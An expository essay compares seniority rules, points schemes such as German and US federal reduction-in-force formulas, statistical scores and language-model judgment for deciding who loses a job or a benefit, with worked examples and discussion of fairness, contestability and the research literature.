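# Mechanical rules and model judgment in ranking people for layoffs and benefit cuts

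## What it means to rank people by rule, by score or by judgment

A layoff, which British law calls redundancy, is a dismissal because an employer needs fewer workers. Layoffs and benefit cuts are both adverse decisions, meaning they take something from a person, and someone has to decide who bears the loss. Suppose an employer must cut two of its ten staff. It can rank the ten by hiring date and dismiss the two who joined last. It can score each person's record with a formula fitted to data on past employees and dismiss the two with the lowest scores. Or it can give all ten personnel files to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and ask which two the business needs least.

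A mechanical rule is a published procedure that turns recorded facts into a ranking, so that anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same order. One example is sorting by hiring date, known as last in, first out. A more elaborate one is a points scheme, or selection matrix, in which the employer adds up each person's points on several criteria and lays off the people with the lowest totals. A statistical score is a number from a model fitted to past data, such as the estimated likelihood that someone will still be with the firm in two years. A computer applies it as rigidly as a hiring-date rule, but the person being scored often cannot inspect it. Holistic judgment means considering everything in a file without fixed weights. Managers have always done this, and a language model does it when told only to read the file and form a view.

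These categories come from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that, for Meehl, a mechanical rule was any well-defined, step-by-step process that a computer could carry out. Statistical prediction was the special case based on past rates. Many mechanical rules make no prediction, such as a hard threshold that determines who gets a tax credit. Meehl used the term "clinical judgment" for whatever a specialist did informally. A 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, quoted in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), described that judgment as happening in the decision-maker's head.

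A language model fits this scheme badly, but it belongs under holistic judgment. Nobody wrote down which factors it should count or how much weight to give each, and a dismissed employee could not reproduce its ranking by hand from the same files. In those respects it is much closer to a manager's opinion than to a seniority list, even though it is mechanical on Meehl's definition because it runs on a computer.

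Still, a model's judgment can resemble a scoring formula. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 synthetic freelancer profiles against 16 project briefs, with each attribute varied independently. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the scores. The model behaved much as if it had a points scheme, but nobody had chosen the points, and the researchers had to recover them from 172,800 scored pairs. The researchers work for the freelance marketplace they studied, the task was hiring, and the model is now old. The profiles also had a fixed list of fields, and scores based on a thick personnel file could well be less regular.

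### Collecting the facts and combining them

Meehl carefully distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining it, but people still confuse the two. Ranking people means first collecting facts about each person, then combining them into an order. Either step can be mechanical or holistic. A hiring date comes straight from payroll, while a performance rating is a manager's judgment, even though it looks like any other fact once it is in the file.

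The layoff rule for US federal employees, in force since September 2, 2026, is a good specimen because it joins a rigid formula to judged inputs. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, sets out the procedure for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. The employing agency takes each person's three most recent ratings from the past four years. A rating of 5 earns 7 points, a 4 earns 5, a 3 earns 3, and anything lower earns nothing. Veterans with a service-connected disability of 30% or more get 5 extra points, and others with veterans' preference get 3. Ties go to the higher tenure subgroup (broadly, career employees ahead of those who do not yet have that status) and then to the person with longer service. OPM's guidance works through a register of six:

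| Employee | Ratings | Rating points | Veterans' points | Total | Tenure subgroup | Service since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | 5, 5, 4 | 19 | 0 | 19 | I | April 2018 |
| Singh | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 | I | August 2013 |
| Morgan | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 | I | January 2020 |
| Taylor | 4, 4, 3 | 13 | 5 | 18 | II | July 2023 |
| Nguyen | 4, 4, 4 | 15 | 3 | 18 | II | November 2023 |
| Owens | 5, 5, 3 | 17 | 0 | 17 | I | May 2016 |

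If one job must go, Owens loses it. Anyone with the register can check this in a minute or two, but the register doesn't show whether Owens deserved that 3.

Which of the same six people is removed depends on the rule the employer picks. Sorting by length of service alone removes Nguyen, while sorting by rating points alone removes Taylor, though both procedures are transparent and give the same answer every time. OPM says its new rule is meant to prioritise performance over tenure and length of service. The earlier regulations put tenure and service ahead of ratings, according to *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority*, a summary by NADO, an association of regional development organisations. Any ordering that starts with tenure would put Taylor and Nguyen below Owens.

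Whether a computer is involved reveals little about whether people are being ranked by rule, by score or by judgment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguish software that runs rules people wrote by hand, software that learns to imitate past human judgments, and software that learns its own rule for predicting some outcome. They add that people can apply a learned rule by hand. An early example, which Recht describes, is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's parole score from the 1920s, calculated by marking each of 21 factors 0 or 1 and adding them up. A spreadsheet can sort employees by hiring date without any judgment, while a manager who picks two names over a weekend uses judgment without software and possibly without guidance. The methods are also easy to combine. An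 employer could have a language model turn written reviews into ratings and feed those into a published points scheme, which would make the combining of information mechanical but not its collection.

### A fixed number of losers

In most layoffs, the employer decides how many jobs to cut before deciding who will lose them, so sparing one person usually puts another at risk. Parts of the federal rule make this trade-off explicit. For a limited period, the agency may not release some employees who have recently returned from military service if it can release another competing employee instead. Many employees who lose their position have a right to take one held by somebody of lower standing, if they qualify for it, so the loss passes to someone lower on the list.

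The employer also chooses the selection pool, which is the group of people it compares with one another. A person who is safe in one pool may be last in another. OPM evidently sees the risk, since an agency that redraws its pool within 90 days before sending out notices needs OPM's approval first.

When a fixed number of people must lose out, only the order around the cutoff matters. If Owens's manager had given a 4 instead of a 3, one step on a five-level scale, Owens would have 19 points, tie with Rivera, and move from last place to first because of longer service. Nguyen would then lose the job, though nothing in Nguyen's own record had changed. If Rivera's 4 had instead been a 3, Rivera would drop to 17 points, tie with Owens, and lose the job because Owens has longer service. But raising Rivera's 4 to a 5 would change nobody's position, since Rivera is already first.

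A method can therefore be accurate on average and still misrank people near the cutoff, where the order decides the outcome. Hoffmann and colleagues ran every pair three times and found that the model's score varied in only 2.48% of cases, by at most one point on a ten-point scale. But the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a one-point change near the cutoff could easily swap two people.

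Ratings can become competitive too. Early in 2026, OPM outlined a cap on how many employees may receive top marks, MeriTalk reported. Under such a cap, giving one employee a 5 can prevent a colleague from receiving one, well before any layoff begins.

### Where benefit cuts differ

When agencies cut benefits, they often apply a threshold, such as an income limit, or a formula that converts an assessment of someone's needs into hours of care, instead of ranking people. Much of the comparison with layoffs still applies. The agency has to collect facts before it combines them, and it can get those facts badly wrong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount the case of an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. And near a threshold, as near a layoff cutoff, a small difference in a recorded fact can determine the outcome.

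Unlike a layoff ranking, a formula for benefit hours does not fix the number of people who lose. If an agency corrects one claimant's file, no other claimant loses hours as a direct result, although a tight budget may lead to that later. A change in the formula can cut everyone's hours at once, which a ranking cannot do. A small error may also reduce a claimant's benefit by only a few hours instead of ending it, unless the formula sorts people into broad bands.

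A claimant can check a threshold or formula against his or her own file. An employee's place in a layoff ranking also depends on everyone else's file, so Owens would need to see the ratings of five colleagues to verify the result. Benefit decisions require the same kind of comparison when the benefit is in short supply. For example, a housing assistance agency with more applicants than places has to put some households ahead of others.

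### Meanings of "fair"

People who call a layoff or benefit cut unfair may be making different complaints. One is that the wrong people lost out, because the employer should have chosen by merit or the agency by need. Owens, who has the second-highest rating points of the six, would have a fairly strong case for this complaint.

A decision can also seem arbitrary because the decision-maker treated like cases differently. Two people with identical records should get identical results, no matter which manager handles the file or when. A mechanical rule meets this standard almost by definition, but a consistent decision can still be arbitrary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, give the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach may be perfectly consistent, but sneaker colour has nothing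 to do with winning races.

A complaint may also concern groups, when women, older workers or disabled workers bear more than their share of the losses. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral criterion can be unlawful if it falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in July 2026 in which this doctrine is central. The employees allege that AI-driven selection disproportionately hit people who had taken protected leave, which Meta denies. Equal burden is hard to measure because different measures of it can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes such a conflict over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend,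 but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were significantly more likely to have received a high-risk score. When the underlying rates differ between groups, no imperfect predictor can equalise both measures.

The remaining complaint is that nobody explained the decision, or that the person had no chance to answer before it took effect. A person may make this complaint even while accepting that the outcome could be right. The encyclopedia treats this as a non-comparative kind of unfairness, because it depends on what the person was due and not on how anyone else was treated. A seniority list that an employer posts without notice or appeal can treat like cases alike and still be unfair in this way.

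### Grounds for a challenge

If Owens receives a notice and wants to fight it, Owens might argue that the facts are wrong, for instance that a clerk entered a 3 when the manager's final rating was a 4. Owens might also argue that the agency misapplied the rule, perhaps by counting a colleague's rating from outside the four-year window, or that the rule itself is wrong because veterans' points should not outweigh better ratings.

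The federal procedure lets employees raise the first two arguments. An employee who receives a layoff notice may inspect the complete register, including names, and the agency must correct any error it discovers and adjust the layoff to match. Employees may appeal to OPM if they believe the agency did not properly follow the statutes or regulations. But the procedure provides no obvious way to argue that the regulation itself awards the wrong number of points.

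Benefit law also separates disputes about facts from disputes about the rule itself. Under the federal regulations for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, an agency need not grant a hearing if the sole issue is a law requiring an automatic change (eCFR). The Supreme Court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) gave welfare recipients a hearing before their benefits stopped, but those recipients were disputing facts. The federal court in *Yee-Litt v. Richardson* (1973) noted that *Goldberg* had left other kinds of challenge undecided. In computer science, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes the same distinction. It gives a formal account of when a person can overturn a decision because of wrong facts or a wrong prediction, and sets aside disputes over the decision-maker's own norms.

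These grounds fit a mechanical rule well and the other methods less well. A statistical score can be wrong about a person even when the facts and arithmetic are correct, because it is based only on what tended to happen with similar people. Holistic judgment involves hardly any rule that could be misapplied, so an employee who finds no factual error has to argue that the whole assessment was unreasonable. The federal rule has some of the same difficulty because its formula treats a manager's rating as a fact. If Owens's manager gave a 3 and Owens thinks the work deserved a 4, Owens would have to change a manager's mind to win the dispute.

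## The case for a mechanical rule

In many countries, seniority became a layoff rule because workers wanted to take the choice away from foremen. In *Desempleo y justicia local*, Elster (2003) describes foremen's discretion over dismissals as a constant source of abuse. Elster, a social theorist, uses the term "local justice" for how separate institutions, such as hospitals, universities and firms, allocate scarce goods and burdens. In his account, workers and unions wanted a more predictable and, above all, more mechanical system. They also wanted to stop firms from using layoffs to get rid of union activists.

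Senior managers sometimes had the same aim. *The Significance of Seniority in Layoffs* (Engelstad, 1998), a comparison of five countries, recounts that American managers around 1900 suspected foremen of protecting friends and relatives at the expense of more productive workers. Some managers introduced seniority rules to prevent this.

A lottery would also have left the foreman nothing to decide, as Elster points out, but Norwegians surveyed in the 1980s strongly rejected drawing lots for layoffs. Unions had their own reasons to prefer seniority. As long as members expect the firm to dismiss fewer than half of them, the longer-serving majority will vote for seniority out of self-interest. Union officers also tend to have long service. Many older workers argue that they have earned their places. Elster accepts this for workers who sacrificed better offers out of loyalty, but not for those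 who stayed because it suited them.

Engelstad gives a less self-interested reason for using seniority. Dismissal for short service implies nothing about a person's competence, so it does less damage to self-respect and gives the next employer no reason to suspect poor work. A merit ranking can't avoid these harms, because whoever comes last is officially the worst. Even so, in the surveys Engelstad cites, only 59% of Norwegians and 47% of Americans preferred seniority as the layoff criterion, while 12% of Norwegians and 37% of Americans preferred productivity.

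### Knowing where one stands

Legal theorists contrast rules with standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator settles what a standard requires afterwards. "Dismiss the most recent hires" is a rule in this sense, whereas "dismiss the people the business needs least" is a standard, because employees learn what it means only when the employer applies it. Kaplow separates this distinction from complexity, so a scheme with four criteria and several ceilings can be as much a rule as one that uses a single date.

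Kaplow is concerned with laws that guide conduct. People cannot change their hiring dates, but knowing the layoff order in advance still affects what they do. Someone with fifteen years' service can take on a mortgage with some confidence, and a recent hire knows to keep an eye on other jobs. Long-serving workers have a reason to stay because they cannot take their seniority to another firm. Elster thinks the lower turnover is one reason employers may accept the rule. But senior workers have less reason to learn new skills if skill does not affect who is laid off.

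This security also depends on the employer keeping its word. Elster describes a non-union firm that promises to lay people off by seniority. If its workers suspect that in a crisis it will keep the most skilled instead, the promise gives them little reason to stay. A union contract makes the promise more credible because the firm can't drop it when the layoff comes.

### How last in, first out works

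The procedure is short, though each step needs a decision that someone should make beforehand.

1. The employer decides how many jobs to cut, and in what kind of work.
2. The employer, often with the union, defines the selection pool. It may be a department, an occupation, a site or the whole firm.
3. Payroll lists everyone in the pool by starting date. The agreement has to say whether service means time with the firm or time in the department, and how to treat breaks and transfers.
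4. The employer counts back from the most recent date until it has enough names. If two people at the cutoff started on the same day, a second criterion breaks the tie.
5. If the agreement allows bumping, a senior worker whose post disappears may take the post of a junior colleague elsewhere, provided the senior worker can do the job.

Bumping can set off a chain of displacements. Suppose a firm closes the post of a machinist with twelve years' service. The machinist takes an assembler's post from someone with six years, who takes a packer's post from someone with one. The packer leaves, although the packing department had no cut, and the machinist and the assembler now have jobs they did not choose. Bumping protects long service across the firm, but it requires retraining and causes disruption. It also reintroduces some judgment, because somebody has to decide whether the machinist can do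 the assembler's work.

Engelstad calls seniority "purely mechanical". It is easy to measure, and any employee can check their own place and everyone else's. Many firms use it only to break ties between workers rated equal in ability. Elster observes that it often decides the outcome anyway, because ability is measured so coarsely that most workers get the same rating.

### A German points scheme

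German employers must consider hardship as well as length of service when choosing whom to lay off. Under section 1(3) of the Dismissal Protection Act, a layoff is "socially unjustified" if the employer gave too little weight to the worker's length of service, age, dependants or severe disability, even if there are pressing business reasons to cut jobs. The Act doesn't set weights for these factors, so employers often use a points scheme. Many agree the scheme with the works council, a body that represents the whole workforce and not only union members.

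The employer first identifies the workers with comparable jobs, who form the selection pool. It may exempt some of them because the business needs their skills. It then scores the rest on the four criteria and dismisses those with the lowest totals. vbw's *Die betriebsbedingte Kündigung* (2024), a guide from a Bavarian employers' association, covers comparability, the social criteria and exemptions under separate headings, and each can be disputed separately.

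One widely copied scheme comes from a 1988 plan that Germany's Federal Labour Court accepted in January 1990. The legal publisher Haufe reprints its terms:

- Service earns 1 point a year for the first ten years and 2 points a year after that. Only service up to age 55 counts, and the maximum is 70.
- Age earns 1 point a year, up to 55.
- Each dependent child earns 4 points, and being married earns 8.
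- Severe disability earns 5 points where it reduces earning capacity by up to 50%, and 1 more for each 10% above that.

Boemke, in *Punktetabelle Falllösung*, a handout for law students at Leipzig, finds the same table in a ruling of December 2002.

The 1988 plan was not wholly mechanical, because its final clause required the employer to weigh matters that the table left out. A 1983 ruling, also in Haufe, had required an individual check for undue hardship in addition to any scheme. By 2015 the court was stricter, holding in a judgment carried by the legal database Omnilex (2015) that employers must leave out factors beyond the statutory four, unless a factor bears directly on one of the four and affects only its weight.

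### Four workers and one job

Suppose a firm must cut one of four comparable jobs. It assigns points under the 1988 plan and counts completed years up to June 30, 2026. Adler is married with two children, Brandt is single, Celik is married without children, and Dietz is single and has a severe disability that reduces earning capacity by 50%.

| Worker | Hired | Service | Age | Family | Disability | Total |
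|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | May 2023 | 3 | 48 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 0 | 67 |
| Brandt | October 2016 | 9 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Celik | February 2021 | 5 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 43 |
| Dietz | March 2012 | 10 + (4 × 2) = 18 | 52 | 0 | 5 | 75 |

Last in, first out selects Adler for layoff, who was hired most recently. The points scheme selects Brandt, who has worked there three times as long as Adler but is younger and has no family to support.

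Under last in, first out, Adler needs only four starting dates to check the result. A contract or first payslip proves Adler's own date, and colleagues usually know roughly when the others started. To overturn the result, Adler would have to show a starting date earlier than Celik's.

Under the points scheme, Brandt can redo the sum at home. Suppose payroll has recorded only Brandt's latest contract, but Brandt joined in March 2015. Eleven years of service are worth 12 points, so Brandt's total rises to 45 and Celik loses the job. Celik has reason to check that the marriage is on file, because without it Celik's total is 35. Adler and Dietz are so far ahead that no ordinary error in their entries would change their outcome.

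Brandt cannot check Celik's total, however, without knowing Celik's age and marital status. The Act requires the employer to give a dismissed worker the reasons for the selection on request. The works council may see more data, which would let it check sums that an individual worker cannot. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 854/11*, the employer had given the council staff lists that showed service, age, dependants and disability for the whole workforce.

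Even when a scheme scores a plain fact, the score can depend on how the fact is recorded. In a June 2012 case in Omnilex (2012), a scheme gave 5 points for each child on the worker's tax card, and one man received points for only one child because his card showed only one. Anyone can read a tax card, but it may not list everyone a worker supports.

### Who draws the pool and sets the weights

An employer that wants to keep Brandt has no need to falsify anything. It can choose different weights. The German courts have dealt with schemes quite unlike the 1988 plan, including one from a 2008 ruling in Haufe, one from July 2012 in Omnilex (2012) and one from 2018 in Omnilex (2018). Applied to the same four workers, none of them removes Adler or Dietz, but they disagree about the other two:

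| Year of ruling | Points per year of service | Points for a spouse | Brandt | Celik | Who goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1, then 2 after ten years | 8 | 42 | 43 | Brandt |
| 2008 | 1.5 | 5 | 28.5 | 24.5 | Celik |
| 2012 | 1, then 2 after ten years | 4 | 42 | 39 | Celik |
| 2018 | 1 | 8 | 42 | 43 | Brandt |

(The 2008 totals are lower because that scheme counts age only from 18.)

The employer has other ways to get the same result. It can exempt Brandt as key staff, and Celik is laid off instead. Under last in, first out, it can leave Adler's team out of the pool, and Celik is again laid off. It can also rank people within age bands, as the parties did in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 42/10*, decided in December 2011, with bands of 25 to 34, 35 to 44, 45 to 54, and over 55. If the fictional firm had to cut two jobs, ranking everyone together would select Brandt and Celik. Taking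 one person from each occupied band would select Brandt and Adler, even though Adler has 24 more points than Celik. Employers defend age bands as a way to keep a balanced workforce, since layoffs under a scheme that rewards both age and service otherwise fall mostly on the young.

Defenders of rules reply that these choices are at least visible. To lower the points for marriage from 8 to 4, an employer has to write the change down and apply it to everyone, and the works council can ask why, whereas a foreman who prefers Brandt doesn't have to record anything. It is also hard to target one person in a large pool by adjusting the weights, because any adjustment changes many other people's positions in the ranking. And employers and unions can bargain over the weights, as Rolls-Royce and the union Unite did in Britain over points for length of service.

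This reply is much stronger when the parties settle the pool and weights before anyone has calculated the totals. In a pool of four, an employer that already has the files can try several schemes and keep the one that selects the person it wants to lay off. The published scheme is then a rule only in form because, in Kaplow's terms, the employer gave it content after the fact. The requirement that US federal agencies get approval for late changes to the pool addresses the same risk.

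Bargaining also requires a union or works council, and Engelstad put the unionised share of American workers in the 1990s at only 10% to 15%. A works council can agree to a scheme that suits the married majority at Brandt's expense, and the courts will not readily undo the agreement. In a ruling on the law of 1996 to 1998, reported in Haufe's *Betriebsbedingte Kündigung*, the Federal Labour Court held that the weights were grossly wrong only if they lacked all balance. An agreed selection can still be challenged, however. In *2 AZR 478/13*, the same court found one woman's selection grossly wrong even under that lenient test.

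### The facts a rule leaves out

Adler may be the best worker of the four. Brandt may be caring for a sick parent, which the 1988 table doesn't count. A mechanical rule leaves out facts like these, and many people would call that unjust.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepts that this will happen. His *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. An official who may depart from the rule whenever doing so would better serve its purpose is using a rule of thumb. Predictability requires accepting these errors, because Celik can rely on the list only if nobody may reopen it for a more deserving colleague.

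Schauer nevertheless thinks that people often overstate the value of predictability, and rests the case for rules mainly on other grounds. In *Playing by the Rules*, a longer work that DeCew (1994) summarises in *Book Review*, Schauer argues that consistency is not enough to justify a rule, because treating cases alike can mean suppressing real differences between them. Predictability is not enough either, because a system could take its rules seriously and still allow revisions.

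One of Schauer's main arguments is that a rule can produce fewer errors than free judgment over many decisions. If a rule gives the wrong result in six cases out of a thousand and free judgment does so in ten, the rule is better, even though anyone can see what went wrong in the six. People tend to imagine a wise judge making the exceptions, but real decision-makers will also make exceptions they should not.

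The figures are only an illustration, and experiments are needed to show whether formulas make fewer mistakes than experts. In layoffs, the parties also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Dismissing Adler is a mistake if the aim is to protect families but correct if it is to reward service. Somebody therefore has to decide on the aim before anyone can use error counts to choose between last in, first out and a points scheme.

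The other argument, about power, does not depend on that agreement. For Schauer, a rule determines who may decide what. A foreman who spares Adler may be right about Adler, but has also overridden a settlement between the employer and the union. If the rule is bad, the employer and the union should change it for everyone. Courts can also correct a rule for everyone. Age points make sense because older workers usually find it harder to get another job, but a simple scale gives the most age points to workers old enough for a full state pension. In *2 AZR 67/16* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that such workers need much less protection on the age criterion. That correction applied to every employer and did not leave each manager to decide how much a particular pensioner needed the work.

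Schauer does not claim that rules suit every setting, and also describes a middle position, in which officials follow the rule unless they see a very strong reason not to. They check quickly for such a reason without reconsidering the whole case. The hardship check in the 1983 German ruling was similar. It would let Brandt cite the sick parent, but Celik, who is one point ahead, could no longer be sure of keeping the job.

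## The case for letting a model weigh the whole file

Brandt's sick parent is the kind of fact Aristotle had in mind in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that every law is general, but some matters are too varied for any general wording to get right. Legislators therefore write what holds for most cases, knowing it will be wrong for some. When one of those cases comes up, the law should be corrected as the lawgiver would have corrected it if present. Aristotle compares this to the lead rule used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of each stone. On this view, the people who wrote Brandt's points scheme may not have thought about sick parents, and whoever applies it should ask what they would have written if they had.

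The argument is harder to apply to a layoff. Aristotle calls a person equitable if he takes less than his due even when the law is on his side. If the firm spares Brandt, Celik takes less without having offered to. The rule may also omit a factor deliberately, as it does where German courts tell employers to consider only the four statutory factors. Aristotle starts from a law and amends it, so equity supports a points scheme with room for exceptions more directly than it supports a model that starts from the files alone.

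### What a model could take into account

Suppose Brandt's file shows a three-month drop in output, several short absences in the same months, and an email asking to change shifts because of a parent's operation. The 1988 points scheme counts none of this. A formula that counted output and absences separately would penalise Brandt twice for one event. A language model can connect the three records and treat them as a family emergency that has passed, without anyone having assigned points to that combination in advance.

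A good manager can do the same for people they know. But in a layoff across three thousand staff, hundreds of managers would read the files, each with a different idea of what counts as hardship. An employer can give one model the same instructions for every file. If Brandt finds a mistake, the employer can correct it and rerun the whole ranking that afternoon.

The OECD suggests that algorithmic management, meaning software that automates or supports managers' tasks, may benefit workers by making decisions more consistent and objective. In its survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions. This is weak evidence, because the managers were judging their own decisions and many of the tools do not involve AI. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no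 effect or a net increase in bias. Among users, 27% reported problems following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

### How a simpler rule can do worse on two counts

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) uses a mathematical model to challenge a reason people often accept crude rules, which is the assumption that such rules gain in fairness what they lose in accuracy. The model is about admitting applicants, but it applies equally well to choosing whom to keep.

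Each person has a record of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function *f* gives the true value of each record. The decision-maker simplifies by sorting people into cells and scoring everyone in a cell at the cell's average true value. A rule is "simple" if every cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, as in "long service, whatever the appraisal", and at least one cell contains people with different true values.

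The model rests on these assumptions:

- The true value *f* is known, so the cell averages are correct.
- Group makes no difference once the record is fixed: *f*(x, A) = *f*(x, D).
- Group D is scarcer among better records. If *f*(x) > *f*(x′), then the ratio of A to D among people with record x is higher than among people with record x′.

A technical condition also rules out coincidental ties. Efficiency is the average value of the people selected, and equity is the share of them from group D.

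Suppose a firm must keep ten of these twenty workers:

| Service | Appraisal | True value | Workers in A | Workers in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Strong | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Short | Strong | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Long | Weak | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Short | Weak | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A rule that ranks only by length of service keeps the ten long-serving workers. Their average value is (6 × 9 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 7.0, and three of them are from group D. If the strong short-service worker from D is instead ranked first, and the two weak long-service workers from A are ranked just below the other long-serving staff, the firm keeps the worker from D and loses one of the two from A. The average rises to (70 − 4 + 8) / 10 = 7.4, and four of the ten are from D.

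Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has an improvement of this sort, one that is at least as good on both measures at every cutoff and strictly better on both at some cutoff. They show that in at least one cell, separating out D members above the cell's average or A members below it produces such an improvement.

However, the improved list treats people differently according to their group. If the firm ignores group and ranks all twenty by true value, the average rises to 8.2, but only two or three of the ten come from D, depending on who gets the last place. This is because, under the third assumption, group D is scarcest among the best records. So a model that judged every file perfectly would beat the service rule on efficiency here, but it would do no better on equity and might do worse. The theorem supports a richer rule that also corrects for disadvantage. Kleinberg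 and Mullainathan point out that the groups need not be legally protected ones, and that decision-makers often already consider factors such as geographic disadvantage. An employer that considered race or sex in the same way could face a discrimination claim.

Their other result supports the whole-file case more strongly. Among the long-serving workers, those in A have an average value of 7.6 and those in D 5.7. An employer who sees only service and group, and has to cut three of these ten, would therefore gain by cutting the three from D. If the employer also sees the appraisals, group adds no information and the incentive disappears. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks widened after the laws took effect, and one interpretation is that employers used race to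 guess who had a record.

### Assumptions that a layoff breaks

No employer has the column of true values, so a model that reads the whole file can only estimate them, and nobody can confirm that a finer ranking is a better one. Extra detail can even make the ranking worse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves note that statistical methods often select a simpler model because it performs better on new cases. There is also no single *f* to estimate until the parties agree on the aim of the layoff.

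The assumption about groups fails if managers rate one group, such as D, more harshly. The same written appraisal then represents better work when it belongs to someone in D, and adding appraisals to the ranking introduces a bias that ranking by hiring date alone avoids. The disadvantage assumption is also strong. If group D had shorter service but equally good appraisals, that assumption would not hold and the theorem would not apply.

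Most points schemes fall outside the theorem too. A total of 43 can come from many combinations of age, service and family, so the people who share it don't form the kind of cell the theorem requires. Last in, first out is closer, since it uses only one feature, but it keeps the longest-serving workers whether or not they are worth more to the firm.

### The objection to deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight consequential ones, including a hiring platform and a tool for setting bail. They identify seven flaws and report evidence of all seven in each of the eight systems, though some of the evidence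 is circumstantial. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that whoever deploys one should have to show how it avoids the flaws.

A language model told to read a file and form a view only partly fits Wang and colleagues' definition. They exclude models that imitate past human judgments, which they think inherit all the limitations of those judgments except inconsistency. But the question "whom will the business need least?" is about the future, and they say their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition.

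Several of the flaws also affect rules that make no predictions. The table shows whether each of the seven applies to a model that forecasts each worker's performance and to a last-in, first-out rule.

| Flaw | Forecast of performance | Last in, first out |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not give good decisions | The best individual performers may not make the best team | Keeping senior staff may not help the firm either |
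| The measured target differs from the real goal | Sales or ratings stand in for usefulness | Applies if service stands in for skill, but not if service is what the firm means to reward |
| Training data differ from the people judged | The data may come from another firm or a better economy | No training data, though the rule can go out of date |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | Many forecasts will be wrong | Makes no forecast |
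| Groups fare differently | No imperfect score can equalise all error rates when groups differ | Losses fall on whichever groups the firm hired last |
| People cannot contest the result | Workers need the data, the model and help understanding both | A few dates settle most disputes |
| People game the measure | Workers chase whatever raises the score | A worker cannot change a hiring date |

Seniority faces much the same complaints about proxies, group effects and untested consequences. But it has a clear advantage when workers want to check a result or might try to manipulate it.

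Even perfect forecasts would leave a gap between prediction and decision. Rambjer (2025) argues in *Prediction versus Discretion* that the jobseekers at highest risk of staying unemployed are not necessarily those whom a programme helps most. Real forecasts are also often worse than their sellers claim. Wang and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used. Its maker, Epic, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study measured 0.63. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, and guessing would give 0.5.

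Wang and colleagues also hold that a system that imposes burdens needs more justification than one that hands out opportunities. By that standard, an employer would need a stronger case for a predictive layoff ranking than for a similar hiring tool. They recommend, as one alternative, returning to published categories, as the United States did with early COVID-19 vaccines. Healthcare workers went near the front partly because they deserved it. The public could argue about the order, and people could plan around it.

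### The flaws of the alternative

Defenders of prediction reply that published categories have problems too. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) studied waiting lists for US housing vouchers and formulas for funding schools. They found that the usual alternative to an algorithm was a hand-made rule, in which officials choose which attributes matter, divide measures such as income into bands, and decide which bands get priority. In Wang and colleagues' summary of the complaint, officials seldom state their goals precisely or test whether the rule achieves them, and organised groups can get a favoured category added, such as veterans. Owens lost a job to colleagues who had lower ratings but also had veterans' points. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their rules, and that across a range of tasks a well-designed formula simple enough to work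 out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning.

The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues criticise. Until August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, relied on professional judgment alone when deciding whether to investigate a report of child neglect. Since then, they have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

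*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares reports from before and after the change. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children, and the tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Needless investigations and failures to identify a child at risk became less common for both groups.

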